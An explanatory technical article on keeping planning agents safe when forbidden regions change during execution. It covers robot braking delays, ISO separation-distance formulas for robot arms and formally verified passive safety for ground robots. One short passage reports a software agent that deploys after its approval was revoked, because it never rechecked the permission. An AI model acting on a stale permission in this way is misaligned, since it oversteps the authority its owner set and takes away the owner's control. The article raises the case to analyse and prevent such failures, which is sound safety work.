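# Time-varying constraints: keeping a planning agent safe when the forbidden regions move during execution

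## What changes when a forbidden region can move

A planning agent is a machine or program that works out a course of action before it acts. Nearly all such agents work under constraints. A warehouse robot must not run into people or shelves, and a program that edits a company's records may change only those its permissions cover. If the constraints stay fixed, the agent can check its plan once and then carry it out. Time-varying constraints change during execution, for example when a person walks into the aisle or an administrator withdraws a permission. Roboticists have worked on the physical version of this problem for decades. The software version, in which a language model acts under rules that people can rewrite at any moment, is much more recent.

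### State, plan and forbidden region

An agent's state at time t, written x(t), is everything about the agent that affects what it can do next. For a mobile robot, this means position, heading and speed. Bekris's *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States* defines a plan as a list of control commands, each with a duration. Carrying out the plan from a given state produces a trajectory, the series of states the robot passes through.

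The forbidden region F(t) is the set of states or actions that the agent must avoid at time t. A trajectory is free of violations if its state x(t) lies outside F(t) at every time t. In *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) express this condition in terms of permitted states. They assign a set of permitted states to each instant and admit a trajectory only if its state at each instant is in the set for that instant.

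An agent that reads its sensors only at t = 0 knows only F(0). Testing the whole plan against that reading shows that x(t) stays outside F(0), but this ensures that x(t) stays outside F(t) only if the region does not change in a way that affects the plan. Bekris avoids this problem by assuming in his definitions that the robot knows the future path of every obstacle. Real agents seldom have this knowledge, so they must use a prediction of F(t) or a bound on it, and any safety guarantee then depends on that prediction or bound.

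Even F(0) is slightly out of date by the time the agent can use it. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), a computer vision paper, gives the example of an algorithm that takes 200 milliseconds to process a camera frame, by which time the car in the frame has moved.

### A closing door

A robot rolls at 1 m/s toward an open door 10 m away. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs one second and 0.5 m to stop. At t = 0 the door is open and the plan "drive straight through" passes its check. At t = 8 s the door closes, with the robot 2 m away. The robot must start braking by t = 9.5 s, when it is 0.5 m from the door, so all delays between the door closing and the start of braking can total at most 1.5 s. If it starts braking at 9.7 s instead, it has 0.3 m left and hits the door at a little over 0.6 m/s. The same kind of stopping-distance calculation comes up for industrial robot arms, with a walking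 person in place of the door.

At the 9.7 s mark, the robot is still outside F(t) but can no longer avoid a collision. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, gives the example of a fast car several metres from a wall, when neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash. Staying out of the forbidden region at each moment is therefore not enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains formally how a controller that only avoids failed states at each step may reach a state where no permitted step remains.

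The agent needs to stay inside the safe set, the states from which it can keep satisfying its constraints, given what it assumes about how they will change. With the door shut and the robot moving at 1 m/s, the safe set ends half a metre before the door. At lower speeds it extends closer to the door. The term also has a looser use. *Differentiable Optimization Based Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) applies "safe set" to everything outside the obstacles at a given time, including inevitable collision states.

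With fixed constraints, an agent that starts in the safe set can leave it only through its own actions or a disturbance to its motion. When a forbidden region can move, that movement can also take the agent out of the safe set. Suppose the door stays open until t = 9.7 s and then slams. The robot has done nothing different, but it is suddenly in a state where no reaction is quick enough to save it. If it had allowed for a slam from the start, it would have approached more slowly, so the safe set depends on how the region is assumed to change as well as on the robot's brakes. If the door can shut instantly at any moment, the robot can never go through with a guarantee of safety, because it would have to be able to stop at every point up to the threshold.

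### The planning loop and its delays

Agents cope with change by repeatedly sensing, planning and acting. In the robot architecture described in the dissertation, a perception module turns sensor data into a map and a list of moving objects, planners turn these into a short stretch of motion, and a controller turns the motion into motor commands. Re-planning means computing a new plan during execution from the latest state and constraints. The reaction time is the delay between a change in the constraint and the agent's first response to it.

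Every stage adds some delay. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) gives timings for a small drone that dodges thrown balls. Processing one radar frame took about 14 milliseconds. The median time from first tracking the ball to deciding to evade was 61 milliseconds, because the system could collect several more frames before triggering. The evasive manoeuvre then took about a third of a second. Waiting for better evidence therefore took roughly four times as long as computing, and moving the drone took much longer than either. These measurements start at first detection, so they exclude any time the ball was in the air before the radar picked it up.

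The planning cycle adds a delay that is easy to overlook. Bekris describes planners that work in fixed cycles. At the start of each cycle the robot updates its model of the surroundings, and during the cycle it computes the motion for the next one. Suppose the robot at the door has a one-second cycle that starts on the full second. If the door closes just after the update at t = 8 s, the closure enters the model at t = 9 s, and the first plan that accounts for it begins at t = 10 s, when the robot is at the door and still at full speed. If the door closes just before the update at t = 8 s, the robot brakes at t = 9 s and stops half a metre short. A difference of a few milliseconds in when the door closes can therefore decide whether the robot crashes, and a handful of test runs could easily miss the bad case. In the worst case, nearly two full cycles pass before the robot responds to a change,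 so this robot would need a cycle of at most 0.75 s, even if nothing else added delay.

More careful planning can make the robot less safe if it delays the response to new observations. According to the dissertation, computing the safe set exactly takes seconds to minutes, even for robots with only a few state variables, and each new observation would require a new computation. A robot with 1.5 s to spare cannot wait for that. Bekris likewise notes that slower checks of whether a state is safe give stronger assurances but delay the use of new sensor data. In the cycle he describes, the robot therefore keeps a fall-back manoeuvre that it has already checked, and follows it if the planner finds nothing in time. Recursive feasibility is the separate question of whether the robot will still have such a fall-back at every later step.

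*Guaranteeing Safety in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, a 1999 technical report, states the underlying problem: "A perfect plan is useless if it cannot be produced in time". The report's algorithm treats its own worst observed running time as part of the planning problem. In simulation, it steered a robot past well over a million obstacles without a collision.

Language-model agents have the same difficulty over longer timescales. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that reasoning models are conventionally trained in environments that stand still until the model has finished thinking. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the agent thinks. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. When they cut the time per game step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000,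 the average score of an agent that reasoned at length before acting fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one typical failure, the agent drove a snake into a wall because the snake had moved forward while the agent was planning its route.

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two models on games that either paused during each response or kept running. GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only scores predefined choices, takes about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six game types when the games paused. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, against 13.51 for Jev. Pan, Li and colleagues call the time from an observation to the moment when the resulting action takes effect the "action age". This is the quantity that matters for safety, because the world can change before the action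 takes effect. The scores measure progress in games rather than violations, so they are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would break a rule. They do show that a model can do well when the world pauses and badly when it keeps moving. Speed alone is not enough either, since no model tested without further instruction averaged more than 16.62.

### Three kinds of change

How much delay an agent can tolerate depends a good deal on what kind of change the forbidden region can undergo in the meantime.

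People, vehicles and other robots move continuously and at limited speed. If nobody in a hall moves faster than 2 m/s, then a person whom a stationary robot saw 6 m away half a second ago is still at least 5 m away. This assumption of bounded motion lets the agent calculate how far an obstacle could have moved since it was last observed and keep a safety margin that covers that distance.

A lane closure or a slamming door is an abrupt switch. The forbidden region covers new ground instantly, so no finite speed describes the change. This does no harm in itself if the agent knows about the switch beforehand. The framework of Fisac and colleagues allows targets and constraints that change shape over time, including a target that splits in two or disappears, but the whole schedule must be known before the calculation. If the robot had known at t = 0 that the door would close at t = 8 s, it could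 have sped up to average more than 1.25 m/s, or planned to stop. The dissertation likewise treats a constraint with a specified course over time as a different mathematical problem from replacing the constraint when new information arrives. For an unannounced switch, the agent needs a bound on something other than speed, such as a minimum notice period or a list of the places where a switch can occur.

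Whether a forbidden region moves continuously or jumps depends partly on what the agent can see. A person who steps out from behind a shelf has moved at walking pace throughout, but in the robot's model the forbidden region has jumped. Bekris reports that Alami and colleagues addressed this by having the robot treat the edge of its field of view as if moving obstacles were already there. The robot can then handle a sudden appearance as bounded motion, but it drives more slowly near blind corners.

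A change in a written rule or permission has no speed, and the agent has no measurable distance from the permission's edge. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under an approval, which the owner then revokes. The files and the target haven't changed, so checking them reveals nothing, and the agent deploys without authority. A camera sooner or later reveals a person, but the agent's ordinary observations may not reveal a revoked permission, so someone has to notify the agent or it has to check again. Security researchers call this general pattern time-of-check to time-of-use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) defines it for language-model agents as a change to external state, such as a file, after the agent has validated it and before the agent uses it. A bound is still possible, but it has to concern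 time or the order of events. For example, it could limit how long before the commit, the moment an action takes lasting effect, the agent last read the permission.

### What a guarantee covers

No agent can be safe against every possible change. *Differentiable Optimization Based Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* mentions a robot whose fixed base cannot dodge an oncoming obstacle, and a robot much less agile than the obstacle. It excludes both cases and assumes that some safe sequence of controls exists. All guarantees in this field depend on a similar condition and have the form "if the change stays within this bound, no violation occurs".

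For the robot at the door, a guarantee might be that the robot will not hit the door if the door never closes while the robot is less than 2 m away from it and the total delay never exceeds 1.5 s. The second condition concerns the agent itself and is easier to forget. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that proofs for continuous time do not automatically carry over to a controller that samples its sensors at intervals or acts late. A failed condition does not always lead to an accident. Mandaokar and Rinner state that if their drone starts to evade later than their limit allows, it may still miss the ball, but their analysis no longer ensures that it will.

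A worst-case guarantee holds for every change within the bound. A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of a violation, or its expected size, under an assumed distribution of changes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats both as legitimate extensions of the same idea, that the agent should remain in a set from which it can stay safe. But they give users very different protection. Suppose the robot's delay stays under 1.5 s in 99% of cases, and the door closes each time with exactly 2 m to go. Each closing then carries a 1% risk of collision, and over a hundred independent closings the chance of at least one collision is about 63%. The 99% figure holds only while the delays keep following the measured distribution.

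Worst-case reasoning can leave a self-driving vehicle with no safe plan, according to Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria. If the vehicle treats every place that an obstacle could reach as forbidden, the forbidden areas grow as it looks further ahead, until they cover the whole road. Probabilistic models avoid this, but in his view they can only minimise the risk of collision and cannot formally guarantee safe motion. Schoellig and colleagues use "guarantee" more broadly, to include a proven limit on a probability. Fraichard proposes keeping the worst-case form on the principle "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." A vehicle that cannot rule out every collision may still be able to guarantee that it will be standing still if one happens.

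## A robot arm that must stop for a walking person

Factories have traditionally kept robot arms behind fences. Where people and robots share a workspace, a person can walk up to a moving arm, and the forbidden region is the space around that person. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops to keep at least a protective separation distance from the person while it moves. The fallback is always to brake to a standstill, which keeps the safety calculation simple enough to do by hand.

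The method became established through ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe it as the first comprehensive framework for people and robots working together. The second edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics* (2025), includes most of the specification's requirements. Speed and separation monitoring now has its own clause there, and a binding annex covers the separation distance. The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can verify only a whole application as collaborative, including its tools, workpieces and layout. Under the distance formula, for example, the same arm needs more room if its sensors are slower or if its load prevents it from braking hard.

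### The distance, term by term

Suppose a person and the arm move straight towards each other, the person at walking speed K and the arm at speed v. The arm continues at speed v for a reaction time R, which here includes the time the brakes take to engage, then slows uniformly to a stop over a further time B. The table uses K = 1.6 m/s, v = 1 m/s, R = 0.1 s and B = 0.4 s.

| Part of the distance | Formula | Example |
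|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts and stops | K(R + B) | 0.8 m |
| Arm's travel during the reaction time | vR | 0.1 m |
| Arm's stopping distance | vB/2 | 0.2 m |
| Intrusion allowance and two position uncertainties | A | 0.2 m |
| Protective separation distance | S | 1.3 m |

The stopping distance has a factor of one half because the arm's average speed is half its initial speed when it decelerates uniformly to a stop. The intrusion allowance covers how far a person's hand or arm can reach into the sensor's detection zone before the sensor registers it. The two position uncertainties cover errors in locating the person and the robot, respectively.

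The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total. Each additional 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m, since the person and the arm both keep moving at full speed during that time. If the arm can brake only half as hard, the total rises to 2.14 m, mostly because the person walks farther before the arm stops.

Some sensors need an allowance larger than 0.2 m. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of a robot guarded by an overhead 3D sensor. The guidance treats everything within the robot's reach as hazardous, so the required distance does not include the robot's own travel. It does include the 0.48 m that a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers in the 0.3 s the system takes to react and stop. If the sensor can reliably detect objects 55 mm across, only a forearm and hand can get past it undetected, and the required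 distance is 0.97 m. If it can only detect objects 70 mm across, it may miss a whole outstretched arm, and the distance rises to 1.45 m.

### From distance to permitted speed

While the robot is working, its controller needs the formula the other way round. It has a measured distance S and must find the highest speed at which the arm may move towards the person. With a constant deceleration a, the stopping time is B = v/a, and the sum becomes:

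S = K(R + v/a) + vR + v²/(2a) + A

Solving this quadratic equation for v gives the speed limit:

v = √(K² + (aR)² + 2a(S − A)) − aR − K

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression. In the example, the deceleration is 2.5 m/s², and the arm may approach at 1.56 m/s when the person is 2 m away, 1 m/s at 1.3 m and 0.52 m/s at 0.8 m. The speed limit reaches zero at 0.36 m, because the allowances and the distance the person walks during the reaction time add up to the whole gap.

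An arm that keeps to this limit can always stop before a person walking at K or slower reaches it, so it has recursive feasibility. The person may still walk into the arm once it has stopped, so the guarantee is a form of passive safety. The limit applies only to motion towards the person. The arm may retreat at full speed, and some of the methods below use this.

### How fast a person can approach

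The calculation depends on the person moving no faster than K. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13855:2010) sets approach speeds for walking and upper-limb movements, and describes them as proven in practical experience. It excludes running, jumping and falling. The current edition (ISO 13855:2024) excludes the same three and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than its values. The walking speed is still 1.6 m/s, according to DGUV. The new edition adds a method for calculating the distance to a moving hazard.

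The revision of ISO 13855 does not automatically apply to robot cells, because ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition by date, and under its rules only the cited edition applies. This makes no difference for a person who is running, since neither edition covers running.

In the worked example, suppose someone runs at 3 m/s towards an arm that begins its reaction at a distance of 1.3 m. Even with perfect position measurements, the runner reaches the arm after about 0.34 s, while the arm is still moving at 0.4 m/s. If the measurements are perfect and nobody reaches ahead of their measured position, the 0.2 m allowance covers a person moving at up to 2 m/s. But the allowance is meant to absorb errors, and a cell that uses it to cover fast walkers has none left for that purpose.

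The standards also limit who may be present. ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and whose operators are working adults. ISO 13855:2024 covers people aged 14 and over. The bound on the forbidden region's motion therefore depends partly on workplace rules that the employer has to enforce through training and access control.

### Measuring the person's speed

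A cell can measure the person's speed instead of assuming a fixed value. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test system built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that does this. Laser scanners measured the position and velocity of people and other moving objects in the workspace, and the robot reported its own. The system then computed the safe distance, using an equation proposed for the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and commanded the robot to stop or restart. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gives guidance on applying the specification's method, and also describes monitoring as the task of an external observer system built into the cell. The safety guarantee then depends on that system's accuracy and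 delays as well as on the robot's brakes.

Using measured walking speeds can make the robot more productive, but the safety guarantee then depends on how the system handles a person who speeds up. According to Tonola and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 recommends 1.6 m/s for cells that cannot feasibly measure walking speed. Suppose the cell in the example does measure it and finds a person standing still 1.3 m away. With K = 0, the formula allows the arm to approach at 2.1 m/s instead of 1 m/s. If the person starts walking at that moment, the arm would travel 1.1 m in the 0.94 s it needs to stop, while the person could walk 1.5 m, so they would collide well before the arm stopped. The fixed value of 1.6 m/s covers a sudden start, but a measured speed does so only if the system also allows for how quickly the person can accelerate.

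### The cost in stopped work

The fixed value can keep the arm at a crawl or a standstill while a person works beside it without ever walking towards it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German system integrators, the firms that build robots into production lines. Three quarters of the respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Unnecessary stops can also undermine safety. DGUV warns that people have an incentive to tamper with a detection zone if they trigger it too often by accident.

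Bajrami and colleagues tried to reduce the stops without relaxing the bound. In the cells they studied, a laser scanner monitors a protective zone in front of the robot and stops the arm if anyone enters. A large zone lets the arm move fast, but people who are only passing by keep entering it. A small zone avoids those stops, but the arm must move more slowly or brake harder, which may not be possible with a heavy load. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

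The system records people's movements over several shifts with a camera. It then replays the recorded paths against each permissible zone size, counts the stops each size would have caused, and weighs them against the time lost to slower motion. In one cell it recommended reducing the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across two working factory cells. The sample is small, and confidentiality agreements prevented publication of the full data.

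The method does not relax the safety assumptions. Every candidate zone satisfies the formula with K = 1.6 m/s, and a safety engineer reviews the recommendation before anyone applies it. If the camera data misrepresent how people use the area, the cell may be less productive, but it remains as safe as before. Even so, the researchers could not recruit any test customers beyond the two companies, and those two were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment.

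### Re-planning the path around the person

Tonola and colleagues also keep the standard speed limit, but let the robot choose a path on which the limit slows it less. Their planner, MARSHA, starts with several precomputed paths to the goal. As the person moves, it estimates how long each possible path would take, including the slowdowns the safety module would impose, and switches to the one with the lowest estimate. A longer route that stays away from the person can be quicker than a direct one on which the arm has to wait.

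The planner may take up to 200 milliseconds for each update without weakening the guarantee, because a separate safety module applies the speed limit whatever path the planner has chosen. The arm can therefore plan carefully and still react quickly, whereas these goals conflict in an agent with a single planning loop.

The researchers tested MARSHA on a UR10e, a commercial robot arm, while an operator worked at the same table for 5, 10 or 20 seconds. They ran 50 simulations and 20 trials on the real robot for each duration and method. One baseline only adjusted the robot's speed. Another, MARS, also re-planned but looked for the shortest collision-free path, which often took the arm close to the operator and made the safety module slow it down. In the 20-second simulations, MARSHA completed the movement in about 60% less time than either.

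The gap was smaller on the real robot, which the researchers limited to 30% of its maximum speed. At that speed the operator had often left before the arm reached the re-planned part of its path. Simulations with the same speed cap also showed a smaller gap, which supports this explanation. The 60% figure is therefore best read as the gain for a fast robot and a person who stays for some time.

MARSHA was also no faster than speed adjustment alone under the most cautious safety settings. The researchers tested 16 combinations of allowance, reaction time, walking speed and deceleration. With an allowance of 0.3 m, a reaction time of 0.3 s, a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a deceleration of 0.1 m/s², the formula lets an arm 2 m from the person approach at only 7 cm/s. Re-planning cannot help much if every available path passes through the area with this strict a limit.

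The approach keeps the walking-speed bound but requires more detailed sensing. A scanner only has to detect that someone has entered a zone, whereas MARSHA uses the positions of the person's head, torso, arms and hands. Tonola and colleagues call this reliance on robust perception a potential limitation. Their simulations used a mannequin with position errors of at most 3 cm in place of the operator, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the camera loses sight of an arm.

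### Predicting separation from acceleration

The largest reported gains come from changing the assumption about the person. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) estimate the person's current velocity and acceleration. They then calculate the smallest distance between the robot and the person that would occur while the robot reacted and braked to a standstill, assuming that the person's acceleration along the line to the robot stays constant during that time. A barrier function, which is non-negative exactly when this predicted minimum is at least 0.25 m, determines which movements the controller permits.

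Two controllers use this prediction. Method I follows the planned path as closely as the safety condition allows and may swerve any distance from it. Method II can also slow down along the path, and it limits how far the arm may stray. The baseline uses the standard speed limit with a fixed human walking speed of 1.6 m/s and never leaves the path. All three controllers repeated the same pick-and-place task in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, with the same recorded human movements.

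| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% |
| Method I | 994 | 62.91% |
| Method II | 789 | 92.91% |

The baseline took about six minutes per lap and Method II about 19 seconds. Method I was faster, but it missed more than a third of its target points, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace. Its lap count is misleading for a job that requires the arm to visit those points.

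The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from predicting acceleration, because both new controllers can also move off the path, which the baseline cannot do. Testing a controller with the standard speed limit and the same freedom to swerve would separate the two effects. The results from MARSHA suggest that freedom of movement alone can save a good deal of time.

The prediction also offers weaker protection against a sudden start. An arm moving at 1 m/s, with the study's reaction time of 0.15 s and deceleration of 2.5 m/s², needs 0.55 s to stop. In that time, a person who accelerates towards it from rest at 2 m/s² covers 0.30 m, which exceeds the 0.25 m margin, and that margin also has to absorb sensor errors. The controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, but if the arm was already at its limit when the person moved, even an immediate response comes too late. Parma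 and colleagues acknowledge that the constant-acceleration assumption requires a conservative margin and suggest increasing it where the estimates are uncertain. A larger margin would reduce the productivity gain.

The condition sometimes failed in the paper's test on a real UR10e with live tracking of a person. The barrier function was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, who had approached faster than predicted. The arm could not reverse immediately, so it braked and then retreated. A negative value means the predicted distance had fallen below the margin, which need not lead to contact. But it conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety", unless the guarantee excludes people who approach faster than predicted. The paper does not count such moments for any of the three controllers, so its figures show how much faster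 the robot worked but not whether it kept its distance equally well.

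## Ground robots and cars that promise not to cause a collision

Unlike a robot arm in a cell, where the employer decides who may approach, a delivery robot or a car moves among people and vehicles that its maker does not control. Any of them may run into it even after it has stopped, so the maker cannot promise that no collision will ever happen. Roboticists have developed weaker guarantees that a robot can meet on its own, and developers of automated cars use a related one for traffic.

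### Why nobody can rule out every collision

Bekris formally defines a state x(t) as an inevitable collision state if every plan of unlimited duration that starts there leads to a collision at some time. A state is safe if at least one such plan avoids every obstacle indefinitely. The duration must be unlimited because a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. For example, a robot in a dead-end alley with a lorry slowly backing towards it may have ten seconds before the collision but no way to escape.

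No computer can examine infinitely many plans of infinite length, so practical checkers test a few manoeuvres, such as full braking at several steering angles. If one of them avoids every obstacle, the state is safe. If they all fail, the checker treats the state as an inevitable collision state, even though an untested manoeuvre might have worked, so it errs only on the side of caution.

The harder problem is that the definition requires knowing the future path of every obstacle. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, represent an obstacle with unknown intentions as a disc that grows at the obstacle's top speed. As in Fraichard's argument about self-driving vehicles, these discs cover the whole area if the robot looks far enough ahead. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state,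 even standing still, so the test no longer separates careful from reckless driving.

Some earlier researchers proved that a robot can avoid every collision, but only under strong assumptions. One proof requires the robot's top speed to be a certain multiple of the obstacles' top speed. Another requires that obstacles first appear beyond a minimum distance, which depends on their number, size and speed. Bouraine and colleagues call such assumptions questionable. A van, for instance, can back into a delivery robot that has stopped in a corner, whatever the robot's software does.

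### Passive safety and passive friendly safety

Passive safety is the guarantee that if a collision happens, the robot is already at rest. The robot only has to look ahead as far as its braking time, because a collision after it has stopped does not violate the guarantee. This makes passive safety achievable among obstacles whose intentions are unknown.

Passive safety is a rather weak promise. A robot that rolls out from behind a parked car and stops 10 cm in front of a cyclist satisfies it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer objected in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013) that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where the other party can no longer avoid the crash.

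Passive friendly safety requires the robot to stop in time and to leave others enough room to react and brake. The robot must therefore know their top speed, longest reaction time and weakest braking power. Collisions can still happen, because a driver who has room to stop may not do so. In that case, Mitsch and colleagues consider the driver to blame and the robot safe.

If everything that moves in an area is passively safe, no collisions happen there. Bouraine and colleagues reason that any collision involves at least one moving party, and that party was therefore not passively safe. People could rely on this in a warehouse that runs only passively safe robots, but not on a street.

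### A proof that a computer has checked

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves passive safety for a wheeled robot using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The robot and its surroundings form a single model that alternates between control decisions and continuous motion under differential equations. The theorem covers every possible run of this model, including those that no test or simulation has tried.

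The robot in the model drives forward along circular arcs. At least once in every control period e, it chooses a new arc and either accelerates at A or brakes at b. An obstacle may move in any direction at any speed up to V, and may change both instantly. No real pedestrian can do that, but the assumption keeps the model simple and covers every pedestrian who stays below V.

The robot may accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle exceeds

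D = v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + e(v + V))

where v is its current speed. The table splits the last term into the robot's share and the obstacle's share, and uses v = 1 m/s, V = 1.5 m/s, A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s.

| Term | What the distance covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v²/(2b) | Robot's braking distance from its current speed | 0.250 m |
| Vv/b | Obstacle's approach during that braking | 0.750 m |
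| (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev) | Robot's travel during one period of full acceleration, and the extra braking distance this causes | 0.158 m |
| (A/b + 1)eV | Obstacle's approach during that period and the extra braking time | 0.225 m |
| D | Required distance | 1.383 m |

The sum has the same structure as the robot arm's protective separation distance, except that the robot may still be speeding up when the obstacle starts to approach. The obstacle's movement accounts for about 70% of the total.

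### Why the distance is enough

The proof depends on a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every pass through the control loop. The invariant is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b, so it could brake immediately and stop before the obstacle reaches it. In the example, a robot moving at 1 m/s must be more than 1 m from the obstacle.

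The proof has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies passive safety, and that no decision breaks it. It holds at the start because the robot starts at rest. It implies passive safety because, while the invariant holds, a moving robot always has some distance left.

Suppose the robot accelerates when the obstacle is exactly at the limit of 1.383 m. After 0.1 s the robot has moved 0.105 m and the obstacle has come 0.15 m closer. This leaves 1.128 m, the distance the invariant requires at the robot's new speed of 1.1 m/s, so the formula for D includes no unnecessary margin for a head-on approach. If the robot instead brakes when the obstacle is 1 m away, the gap after 0.1 s is 0.76 m, the distance the invariant requires at the new speed of 0.8 m/s. Any extra distance at the start remains after the step, so braking is always permitted. The robot therefore has recursive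 feasibility as long as the obstacles' speeds stay below V.

The arithmetic above covers only straight-line motion. Most of the proof deals with curved paths, for which Mitsch and colleagues show that the robot cannot leave a square around its previous position. They simplified the calculation by comparing D with the larger of the north–south and east–west distances to the obstacle. This is cautious but requires more space, since an obstacle exactly diagonal to the robot must be 1.96 m away before the robot may accelerate.

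The proof also showed that the well-known dynamic window algorithm of 1997, which inspired the model, neglects reaction time. The algorithm permits any speed from which the robot can brake before the nearest obstacle. The example robot, moving at 1 m/s toward a wall 0.3 m away, needs 0.25 m to brake, so the algorithm permits its speed. If it starts braking 0.1 s later, only 0.2 m remain, and it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. When reaction time is included, the robot needs 0.41 m even for a stationary obstacle.

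### What inaccurate robots and fast obstacles cost

All the quantities in the theorem are symbols, so it holds for every choice of numbers. Mitsch and colleagues then extended it to robots with imperfect sensors and brakes. An error in the robot's position adds to the distance. When the speed is uncertain, the robot must calculate with the highest speed its measurement allows.

Weak brakes add more to the required distance, which rises in the example from 1.38 m to 2.51 m if a slippery floor may halve the braking power without warning. Robots that can choose intermediate accelerations need slightly less distance. One that only coasts for the next period needs 1.25 m, a distance at which the simpler model would have made it brake fully.

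Another version lets obstacles change direction any number of times between the robot's decisions, rather than only when the robot makes one. The required distance stays the same because the formula already allows for an obstacle that heads straight for the robot throughout.

The bound V on obstacle speed matters most. Suppose a cyclist rides towards the example robot at 5 m/s, and the robot has just found that they are 1.383 m apart. They collide after about 0.23 s, with the robot still moving at over 0.8 m/s. With V set to 5 m/s, the robot would have kept 3.66 m away from the cyclist, but also from pedestrians. The theorem for several obstacles avoids this by giving each obstacle its own top speed, but the robot's sensors must then reliably distinguish cyclists from pedestrians.

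Passive friendly safety adds V²/(2b₀) + τV to the required distance, where b₀ is the obstacle's weakest braking and τ its longest reaction time. With b₀ = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, this adds 1.31 m, for a total of 2.70 m. The robot must keep the extra distance even when it starts from rest, since an obstacle may already be too close to stop. The proof is also harder because it must show that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time. It shows this for straight-line braking, so the obstacle doesn't have to swerve around the robot.

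A robot that never moves satisfies all these theorems. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that a robot following their rules can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. The intersection result requires cross traffic to keep moving at some minimum speed, because no robot can get past an obstacle that stays parked in the middle.

A theorem prover cannot establish that the model matches the real machine. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use a monitor called ModelPlex to compare sensor readings and motor commands with the verified model while the robot drives. If they deviate from the model, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping. In the cyclist example, it could detect that the obstacle is faster than V, but by then the robot may be too close to stop in time. Monitoring therefore helps most with deviations that appear early, such as brakes that have gradually weakened.

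### Robots that cannot see everything

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot knows where all the obstacles are. PassAvoid, the navigation method of Bouraine and colleagues, drops this assumption. Like the robot of Alami and colleagues, it treats the edge of its field of view as if moving obstacles were already there. It can ignore everything farther out, because anything hidden must cross that edge to reach the robot.

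PassAvoid checks for "braking inevitable collision states", in which every way of braking leads to a collision before the robot stops. At each time step, it tests a set of controls, which are combinations of acceleration and steering. It keeps a control only if the robot can follow it for one step without a collision and still brake safely afterwards.

Other methods of this kind also sample a limited number of controls, and they can miss the only safe one. PassAvoid always includes the next piece of a braking manoeuvre it has already checked, so a robot that starts at rest always has at least one permitted control. New sensor readings cannot invalidate the manoeuvre because the discs cover everywhere an obstacle could go without exceeding its top speed.

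Bouraine and colleagues give a written proof that PassAvoid is passively safe, although Mitsch and colleagues describe it as validated only in simulation. Bouraine and colleagues do not give a machine-checked proof that includes the robot's continuous motion. PassAvoid handles sensor coverage of any shape, whereas the closest equivalent in the work of Mitsch and colleagues is a robot that sees a fixed angle ahead. That robot may enter a curve only if it can stop within the part it can see, and it is not responsible for obstacles that come from outside its view. This model suits a road with lanes, where drivers behind are expected to keep their distance, better than a square full of pedestrians.

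### PassAvoid and PassPMP in simulation

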